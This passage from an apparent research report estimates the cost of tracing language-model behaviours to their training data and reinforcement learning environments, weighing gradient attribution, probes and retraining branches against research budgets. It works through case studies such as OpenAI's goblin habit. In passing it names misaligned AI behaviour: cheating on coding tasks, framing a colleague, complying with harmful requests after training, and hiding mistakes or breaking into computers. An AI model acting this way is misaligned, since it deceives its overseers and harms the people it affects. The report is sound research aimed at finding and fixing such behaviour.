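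| EK-FAC, full factors | 0.664, 17 seconds | 0.434, 7 minutes | 0.402, 57 minutes |
| EK-FAC, 64 × 64 factors | 0.699, 15 seconds | 0.420, 50 seconds | 0.303, 126 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.523, 34 seconds | 0.332, 5 minutes | 0.374, 6 minutes |

AdamW-influence also follows an example's effect through later updates and accounts for the Adam optimiser's running averages. The versions that need fewer computing resources use a random sample of the gradient's entries from each layer. The version with the large sample was the most accurate method on both larger models and took less than three minutes. Three of the five researchers who ran this comparison also helped develop AdamW-influence, so an independent test would be valuable.

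Every method scored lower on the 7-billion-parameter model than on GPT-2. The models come from different families, so size may not be the only reason. Sixteen updates are far fewer than the thousands in a large reinforcement learning run, and Lee and colleagues' results show that a method that is accurate over a short period can lose that accuracy over a longer one.

Retraining without the highest-ranked data is a test that takes less compute. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to find the training tokens that most improved a 7-billion-parameter model's score on biosecurity questions. When they retrained the model without the top 10%, its loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The ranking is therefore informative, but this result doesn't show that the order within it is correct.

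### Tests in reinforcement learning

All these tests used fixed text, not rollouts the model generated during training. Nautiyal tested whether gradients could find a known cause in online reinforcement learning. He used the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the nonsense word described earlier, but gave the bonus only during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. An accurate method should rank the rollouts that received the bonus above the others.

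He recorded one gradient per training step. Each method selected as many rollouts as had received the bonus, and he measured what share of those selected had actually received it. Methods that compared the gradients with the planted behaviour got 38–42% right on three seeds, while random selection would get about 9% right.

Ranking steps by gradient size, with no information about the behaviour, got 39–42% right and matched or beat the best of the other methods on two of the three seeds. Groups with identical rewards have no gradient, and the bonus created differences in reward, so steps with a bonus tended to have larger gradients. Among early steps with a nonzero gradient, every method was close to chance. All rollouts in a step shared one gradient, so no method could distinguish between them.

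Nautiyal then generated new rollouts from a checkpoint at step 100 and computed a separate gradient for each. He tested whether each method ranked rollouts containing the word above other attempts at the same task. The average probability the model gave to each rollout's text predicted the word at least as well as the gradients, which had at first seemed to work. By step 100 the model used the word in 82–93% of responses, so a response without it was unusual for the model.

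The next table shows the AUCs after he corrected for this. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The second set of rollouts came from the same checkpoint as the first.

| Seed | Gradient direction | Direction, second set of rollouts | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.63 | — | 0.74 |

Gradient direction, which compares each rollout with the planted behaviour, was clearly better than chance on seeds 1 and 2. On seed 1, it was no longer clearly better than chance when tested on new rollouts from the same model. A developer who tested one model once could therefore conclude either that the method works or that it doesn't.

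Nautiyal had earlier shown, by retraining in a closely matched setup, that the rollouts with the bonus were a cause of the behaviour, but the gradient methods could not reliably find them.

More promisingly, the gradient of the nonsense word alone pointed in a similar direction to the gradient of the behaviour on every seed when Nautiyal measured the behaviour in real responses. The match disappeared when he artificially placed the word at the start of a reply. The signal may be present in a few tokens but get lost when the method sums over a whole rollout.

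This was a small study of one model family, one algorithm and one planted word. Nautiyal computed the gradients for individual rollouts from newly generated text, not from the original rollouts. He did not test EK-FAC or full MAGIC, and he tested only one method on individual rollouts. He looked for individual steps and rollouts, not environments. Averaging over 100,000 rollouts should reduce random error, but it would not remove the bias from gradient size, so an environment where rewards vary widely could still rank highly for many unrelated behaviours.

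Developers can check for these problems at little cost. Recording each gradient's size during the candidate pass adds almost no storage. In the reference case, repeating a query with 1,000 new responses takes about 23 GPU-hours and costs $70. Testing whether the result holds across training seeds costs much more because it requires new runs.

### Why better training is weaker evidence

Influence scores can also help developers choose training data. I-PPO and CROPI do this in reinforcement learning, and their reported results are more favourable than Nautiyal's. Liu and colleagues report a similar gain in supervised training. They scored each batch by how well its gradients matched a target task, then dropped the lower-scoring half. The model's perplexity on the target task was 5.1, compared with 6.3 when it trained on all the data.

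Selecting training examples can work even with quite inaccurate scores. If a score has a correlation of 0.4 with the true value of each example, the top-scoring half is on average about a third of a standard deviation more valuable than the full set, which can clearly improve training over thousands of examples. But a score with the same correlation would rank the most responsible of 50 environments first only about 10% of the time.

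A selection method may also work for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, such as favouring tasks of suitable difficulty or dropping rollouts with unusual gradients. To show that the scores identify causes, researchers would have to compare them with selection by gradient size and check whether removing the highest-ranked data changes the behaviour.

Quirke and colleagues describe a more relevant use. In a 2025 study, Jaburi, one of the library's developers, and colleagues traced emergent misalignment to its training data. This behaviour is hard to express as a query because only a judge can recognise it. The library can use a judge's scores as rewards for several responses and compute the query gradient as GRPO would. Filtering out the data this identified reduced misalignment about as much as using a specialised classifier for harmful text, and sometimes more. This is better evidence than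 a higher task score because the filtering changed the behaviour under investigation.

### What confirmation adds to the price

The largest models in these retraining tests have 7 billion parameters, and none of the tests ranks environments in a large reinforcement learning run. A developer with a 300-billion-parameter model can use gradients to pick out environments that may have caused a behaviour, but would still need retraining to confirm which ones did.

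In the reference case, EK-FAC on a sample of rollouts costs about $4,000. Testing one suspected environment with branches from 80% costs about $560,000, even if runs vary little and the environment changes the behaviour by 20 percentage points. The EK-FAC estimate is therefore less than 1% of the total. Running EK-FAC on every rollout would raise the total to about $720,000, which may be worthwhile if it makes the developer less likely to test the wrong environment.

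When the ranking is uncertain, the developer can remove the top five environments together, which also costs about $560,000. If the behaviour weakens, the developer can run further branches to separate the effects of the five. If it doesn't, the developer has ruled out a large late effect from that group but still doesn't know the cause.

Planting a behaviour could test the attribution method with less compute. Before training, the developer could set one environment to reward a harmless nonsense word, then check after training whether the method ranks that environment first. This would add only one query to the candidate pass. But a text search would also find the word, so success would be weak evidence that the method can trace a behaviour that looks nothing like its cause.

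## Which tracing budgets could developers realistically commit to?

For every training run, a developer could keep complete logs, compare the outputs from different environments and compute gradients for a sample of rollouts for less than 1% of the run's cost. Storing every rollout's gradient costs about 1% of the run, plus the time to write it to disk, if the developer saves the gradients during training, but 43–48% if they compute them afterwards. Properly testing even one suspect environment with branches costs more than the original run, so developers are likely to test only a few suspects, and only for serious behaviours.

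### When a store costs less than repeated passes

Suppose filling a store costs V, keeping it for a year costs M, and each batch of queries costs q. Without a store, fitting the EK-FAC factors costs F, and each batch needs a new pass costing P. The two approaches cost the same after K batches, where

K = (V + M − F) / (P − q)

In the reference case, a rank-one store at f = 64 has V = $167,000 and M = $1,000, and each batch of 1,000 queries costs $32. EK-FAC has F = $9,000 to $14,000 and P = $150,000 per batch. The two methods break even at about K = 1.05 batches, so the store is cheaper overall from the second batch.

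Filling the store takes about as much compute as one pass, so the store becomes cheaper at the second batch almost regardless of the size of the run. Each pass it replaces would have cost $6 million in the larger case, compared with $150,000 in the smaller one.

The comparison changes a lot if the developer would otherwise compute gradients for only 2,000 rollouts per environment. Each sampled pass costs $3,000 in the reference case and $12,000 in the larger case. The table shows the first batch at which a full store becomes cheaper.

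| Alternative to the store | When the developer fills the store | Reference case | Larger case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EK-FAC passes | After training | 2nd batch | 2nd batch |
| Sampled EK-FAC passes | After training | About the 57th | About the 520th |
| Sampled EK-FAC passes | During training | 2nd batch | About the 11th |

Each store covers only one training run, so filling one after training would use fewer resources than sampling only if a developer investigated the same model dozens of times. The better reason to fill one is that a sample can miss rare exploits.

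Li and colleagues calculated similar break-even points between two kinds of store. On Apertus-70B, their most accurate LoRIF store took 20 hours longer to prepare than LoGra's, but processed each batch of 1,000 queries about four minutes faster. Recovering the extra preparation time would take 295,000 queries, more than any investigation of an unwanted behaviour is likely to need. But the extra 20 hours on two GPUs would cost only about $120 at the reference price, a small sum for a tail-patch score more than twice LoGra's.

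### When screening costs less than testing every suspect

A developer can use gradients to decide which environments to test first. Suppose one of N suspects caused the behaviour, and testing a suspect costs c. In random order, the developer tests an average of (N − 1)/2 innocent environments before reaching the right one. Screening saves money if

cost of screening < r · c · (N − 1) / 2

where r is the share of these wasted tests that the ranking avoids.

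If runs vary little and the behaviour changes by 20 percentage points, each suspect needs four branches from the 80% checkpoint, which cost $280,000 in the reference case. The developer can reuse the control branches. If the effects follow a bell curve, a ranking with a correlation of 0.4 with the true effects would avoid about a quarter of the wasted tests with two suspects, a third with five and half with 50.

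A sampled screen costs $4,000 and is therefore worthwhile with only two suspects, saving about $38,000 on average. A full EK-FAC pass costs about $160,000, including its factors, and becomes worthwhile at five suspects, saving about $185,000.

The correlation of 0.4 comes from supervised training on small models. If the correlation were 0.1, the sampled screen would still be worthwhile with two suspects, but the full pass would need about 13. If there were no correlation, neither would be worthwhile for any number of suspects. In reinforcement learning, Nautiyal's corrected results for individual rollouts varied between training seeds and between sets of generated rollouts, so a developer can't assume that a ranking will be informative.

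With 50 suspects, testing all of them costs $32 million, while testing a shortlist of five costs $2.5 million. If the shortlist doesn't contain the cause, testing the other 45 costs another $29 million. A random shortlist contains the cause 10% of the time. One based on a correlation of 0.4 contains it about a third of the time, which makes the expected total almost $7 million lower than with a random shortlist. This ignores the chance that the branches themselves miss the cause.

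In the larger case, a branch costs $2.8 million and a full pass costs $6 million. Both cost about 40 times as much as in the smaller case, so a full pass still becomes worthwhile at five suspects. A sampled screen rises only from $4,000 to $13,000, because the developer processes the same number of rollouts, each four times as long. The screen now costs 0.5% as much as one branch, down from 6%, so it can be worthwhile even if its ranking is very inaccurate.

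### Four budget levels

| Share of the run's cost | Reference case | Larger case | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | About $2,500 | About $13,000 | Complete logs, a comparison of outputs by environment, and gradients for a sample of rollouts |
| 43–48% | $150,000–$167,000 | About $6 million | A gradient store covering every rollout |
| 1.6 to 7 runs | $560,000–$2.5 million | $22 million–$101 million | Confirming branches for one to five suspects |
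| 31 to 92 runs | $11 million–$32 million | $430 million–$1.3 billion | Branches without each of the 50 environments |

To stay below 1% in the reference case, the developer has to reduce the sample to 1,000 rollouts per environment. This costs about $1,500, and fitting the EK-FAC factors on a small amount of text adds about $1,000. Storing the text, rewards and token probabilities of all rollouts costs $6 a month.

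Comparing outputs takes even less compute. For each environment, the developer can check whether the grader gave higher rewards to rollouts that showed the behaviour:

uplift = average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it

Both averages come from attempts at the same task. Suppose the model tries a task eight times. Two responses mention goblins and receive rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, an average of 0.8. The other six average 0.6, so the uplift is 0.2. The goblin responses therefore have higher advantages on average than the others, and the update makes goblins more likely.

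Searching the logs for a word needs no GPUs. For behaviour that a word search can't find, a judge model with 7 billion parameters could score every rollout in the reference case for about $1,200.

### How OpenAI traced its models' goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of this kind. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI noticed the change in November 2025, when users complained that the model was too familiar and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include the two words in a check of verbal habits. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

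The habit of mentioning goblins became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. It first compared responses by personality setting. The user-selectable "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

OpenAI then used its coding tool, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. If the words made no difference to the score, about half the datasets would still show higher scores for them by chance.

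This explained the mentions of goblins in Nerdy responses but not in the others. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's supervised training data. It concluded that the reward had probably started a feedback loop, in which the model used the words more often and later training on its outputs reinforced the habit.

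The evidence is persuasive, but OpenAI does not describe retraining a model without the reward. It both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so even if the habit disappeared from later models, this would not show how much each change contributed.

The comparison also required the behaviour to appear in the training rollouts. It would not work for a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then framed a colleague in an unrelated test, because the coding rollouts would contain no examples of framing to compare. A gradient-based method could in principle connect the framing to the coding tasks.

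GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause of the fondness for goblins. Employees noticed it in GPT-5.5 as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction was not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

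Starting sooner would have helped more than a larger compute budget. A developer could automatically list the words that become more common during each run and calculate their uplift for every reward. Many of the increases would be harmless, so someone would still have to decide which ones to investigate.

### Activations as another inexpensive screen

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a screen that uses a model's activations instead of its gradients. Goodfire studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model trained on 378,000 pairs of accepted and rejected responses. During this training, the model began to comply with some harmful requests it had refused before, but only when they came with an instruction such as a word limit.

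Goodfire took 150 prompts that triggered the change. For each one, it ran the harmful response and the earlier refusal through the model as it was before this training, averaged the activations over each response and subtracted one average from the other. The average of these 150 differences is the probe. Goodfire calculated a similar difference for every training pair and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the probe's direction.

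It then retrained the model without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, and harmful responses fell by 63%. This was a larger reduction than it got using a gradient-based ranking or a language model's toxicity ratings of the responses, although both of these methods did better when it removed the fewest pairs. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%.

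Ranking the data with the probe took about 12 H100-hours and cost $30, compared with 128 H100-hours and $320 for the gradient-based method. The language model judge cost $500. But finding the 150 prompts took much more work. Goodfire started with 8,000 prompts and generated 100 responses for each with and without the added instruction, using the models from before and after training. GPT-5-mini then had to score all of these responses, about 3.2 million in total. A developer who already has good examples of the behaviour can skip this step.

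The probe would probably save less in the reference case than Goodfire's tenfold, much of which probably came from its gradient-based method using several checkpoints. A probe needs only a forward pass, which takes a third of the computation of a gradient. Running it on 2,000 rollouts from each environment would cost about $1,000, compared with $3,000 for computing gradients for the same rollouts.

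The responses in the OLMo dataset came from 20 language models, which are the closest equivalent to environments in this experiment. Removing the data from four of them reduced harmful responses by 84%, but each ranking method picked a different four as most responsible. Goodfire also studied training on fixed pairs rather than online reinforcement learning. A developer could try comparing successful and failed rollouts of the same task, but this is untested.

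### What the larger budgets add

A full store lets the developer read the rollouts that rank highest for a query. Li and colleagues asked a language model to rate how relevant LoRIF's top retrieved example was for each of 1,000 queries, on a scale from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). The average was 3.0 for OLMo-3-7B and 2.9 for Apertus-70B. A developer should therefore expect to read several examples before finding a useful one.

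A pass takes as much compute as the updates, so it is smaller relative to the whole run when sampling takes a larger share of the compute. If updates use 16% of the GPU-hours, as the division of chips in Microsoft AI's largest job suggests, a pass takes the equivalent of 16% of the run's GPU-hours instead of 43%.

Confirming a suspected environment by retraining branches of the run is much more expensive. One suspect needs eight branches, including controls, each starting 80% of the way through the run. Together they cost 1.6 times as much as the original run. Five suspects need 36 branches, which cost about as much as seven full runs. The developer also has to save checkpoints before knowing whether they will be useful. Storing ten full checkpoints costs $8,600 a year, which is 2.5% of the cost of the reference run but only 0.06% of the cost of the larger one.

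Replacing a suspected environment can cost less than proving that it caused the behaviour. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly priced a task at between $200 and $2,000. Copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and accurate copies of complex products such as Slack can cost around $300,000. An environment with 500 tasks might therefore cost between $100,000 and $1.3 million to replace. Testing it would cost $560,000 in the reference case and $22 million in the larger case. Without the test, the developer might replace the wrong environment or buy a new one with the same flaw.

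Leaving out every environment in turn takes 31 runs with three seeds per environment, or 92 with nine. Developers are unlikely to do this routinely on a full-size model. The same 92 runs on an 8-billion-parameter model use about as much compute as 2.5 full-size runs, which is more realistic if the smaller model shows the behaviour.

### How the budgets compare with research spending

Developers already spend most of their research compute on runs they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. At the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% of $141 million and 12.3% of $216 million, respectively, over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data,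 basic research and models that were never released. The margins of error are wide, and the figures measure spending, not computation.

Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending counts only the run that produced the released version as final, and counts the trial runs before it as research. A developer would probably pay for ablations from the research budget too.

The next table compares the cost of tracing with two research budgets. The first is the cost of MiniMax's reinforcement learning run, about $530,000. The second represents a leading developer and is used with the larger case. It is OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2026, which Barber and Denain put at $19 billion.

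| | Share of MiniMax's $141 million | Share of OpenAI's $19 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The reinforcement learning run | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| Full gradient store, filled afterwards | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Branches for one suspect | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Branches for five suspects | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Branches for all 50 environments | 35% | 7% |

OpenAI's largest runs may cost much more than $14 million. If one cost $280 million, branches for five suspect environments would take 11% of the research budget, and branches for all 50 would exceed the entire budget.

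OpenAI's total compute budget is larger still. Epoch AI says the company has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. OpenAI also has to pay for serving users out of that total, and tracing would compete for the rest with experiments that could improve the next model.

Developers have disclosed some tracing work, but public commitments to spend a fixed amount of compute on it are hard to find. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on evaluating environments, monitoring training data and testing how well that monitoring works. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says it examined its training for the root cause of biased reasoning by Claude Mythos 5. While studying why its models sometimes acted harmfully as agents, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training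 on a smaller model, and the rate of harmful behaviour fell only slightly and levelled off early.

### Why reinforcement learning costs less to trace than pre-training

In *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, a report from the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) give a much higher estimate of the resources attribution needs. They expected that computing compressed gradients for all of a large model's pre-training data would take about as much compute as pre-training itself. With 60 billion sequences and 16,384 numbers per sequence, the gradients would fill about a petabyte, which would cost $20,000 a month to store at the reference price.

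This is a reasonable estimate for pre-training. If the reference model had been pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3, a pass over that data would take about 19 million GPU-hours and cost $56 million. The reinforcement learning rollouts contain 1/375 as many tokens, so a pass over them costs $150,000. The pass also reuses saved rollouts instead of sampling new ones.

The advantage shrinks as developers do more reinforcement learning. The larger case has 1.6 trillion tokens, so a pass over them takes about a ninth as much compute as a pass over the pre-training data.

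Cheng and colleagues made a similar argument about fine-tuning. Because it uses far fewer examples than pre-training, they suggested storing about 64,000 numbers per example instead of 16,000. They expected accurate attribution on the largest models to take at least two more years of research, and warned that nobody knew how much accuracy the compression would lose at that scale. Li and colleagues have since built stores for a 70-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data, but could not test them by retraining.

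Tracing only the reinforcement learning stage will miss causes in other stages. In OpenAI's case, the supervised training data also mentioned goblins, so a search limited to environments would have found the original reward but not everything that sustained the behaviour.

### Engineering time, spare chips and delay

For smaller runs, staff can cost more than compute. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, two engineers working for three months cost $250,000. That is more than a full candidate pass in the reference case and about 100 times as much as the sampled screen. In the larger case, it is 4% of the cost of a full pass. The developer can reuse the tracing software on later runs, and some of it already exists. Li and colleagues have published their code, and Nautiyal has released BehaviorTrace, the software he used to check his results. OpenAI says its goblin investigation produced new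 tools for auditing models.

Spare capacity could make gradient passes cheaper. Each rollout's gradient is independent of the others, so the developer can split a pass into small jobs and run them whenever GPUs are free. Denain and Wu note that GPUs used for research often sit idle between experiments. Branches are harder to fit in because they need many GPUs working together for days. If the developer could rent out its idle chips instead, it should count spare GPU-hours at the rental price. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic, Google and other customers, according to Epoch AI.

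Tracing can also delay a release. With 512 GPUs, the reference run takes 9.5 days. A sampled pass takes two hours, a full pass takes four days, and running eight branches one after another takes 15 days. With 4,864 GPUs, the larger run takes 40 days, a full pass takes 17 days, and eight successive branches take 64 days. Running the branches at the same time would avoid most of this delay but would require eight times as many GPUs.

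While the investigation continues, the developer could release the model or start training the next one. Either choice risks letting the problem persist, as in OpenAI's case, where GPT-5.5 was already in training with the same problem.

### The price of a faulty model

The simplest benefit of tracing is avoiding another run with the same fault. If that were the only benefit, a sampled screen in the reference case would be worthwhile if it had at least a 0.7% chance of preventing one faulty run. A store filled after training would need a 43–48% chance. Testing one suspect with branches takes the equivalent of 1.6 runs, so it would have to prevent at least two faulty runs or some other harm.

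A faulty reward can affect several models. OpenAI's models kept their habit of mentioning goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, partly because the company reused model outputs as training data. A faulty model can also cause damage after release that costs far more than its training run.

Whether expensive tracing is justified depends on whether the developer has an easier way to control the behaviour. OpenAI could prompt GPT-5.5 to stop mentioning goblins, and an occasional failure did little harm. A prompt is a much weaker safeguard against a model that hides its mistakes or breaks into other computers, because users may not notice when the prompt fails.
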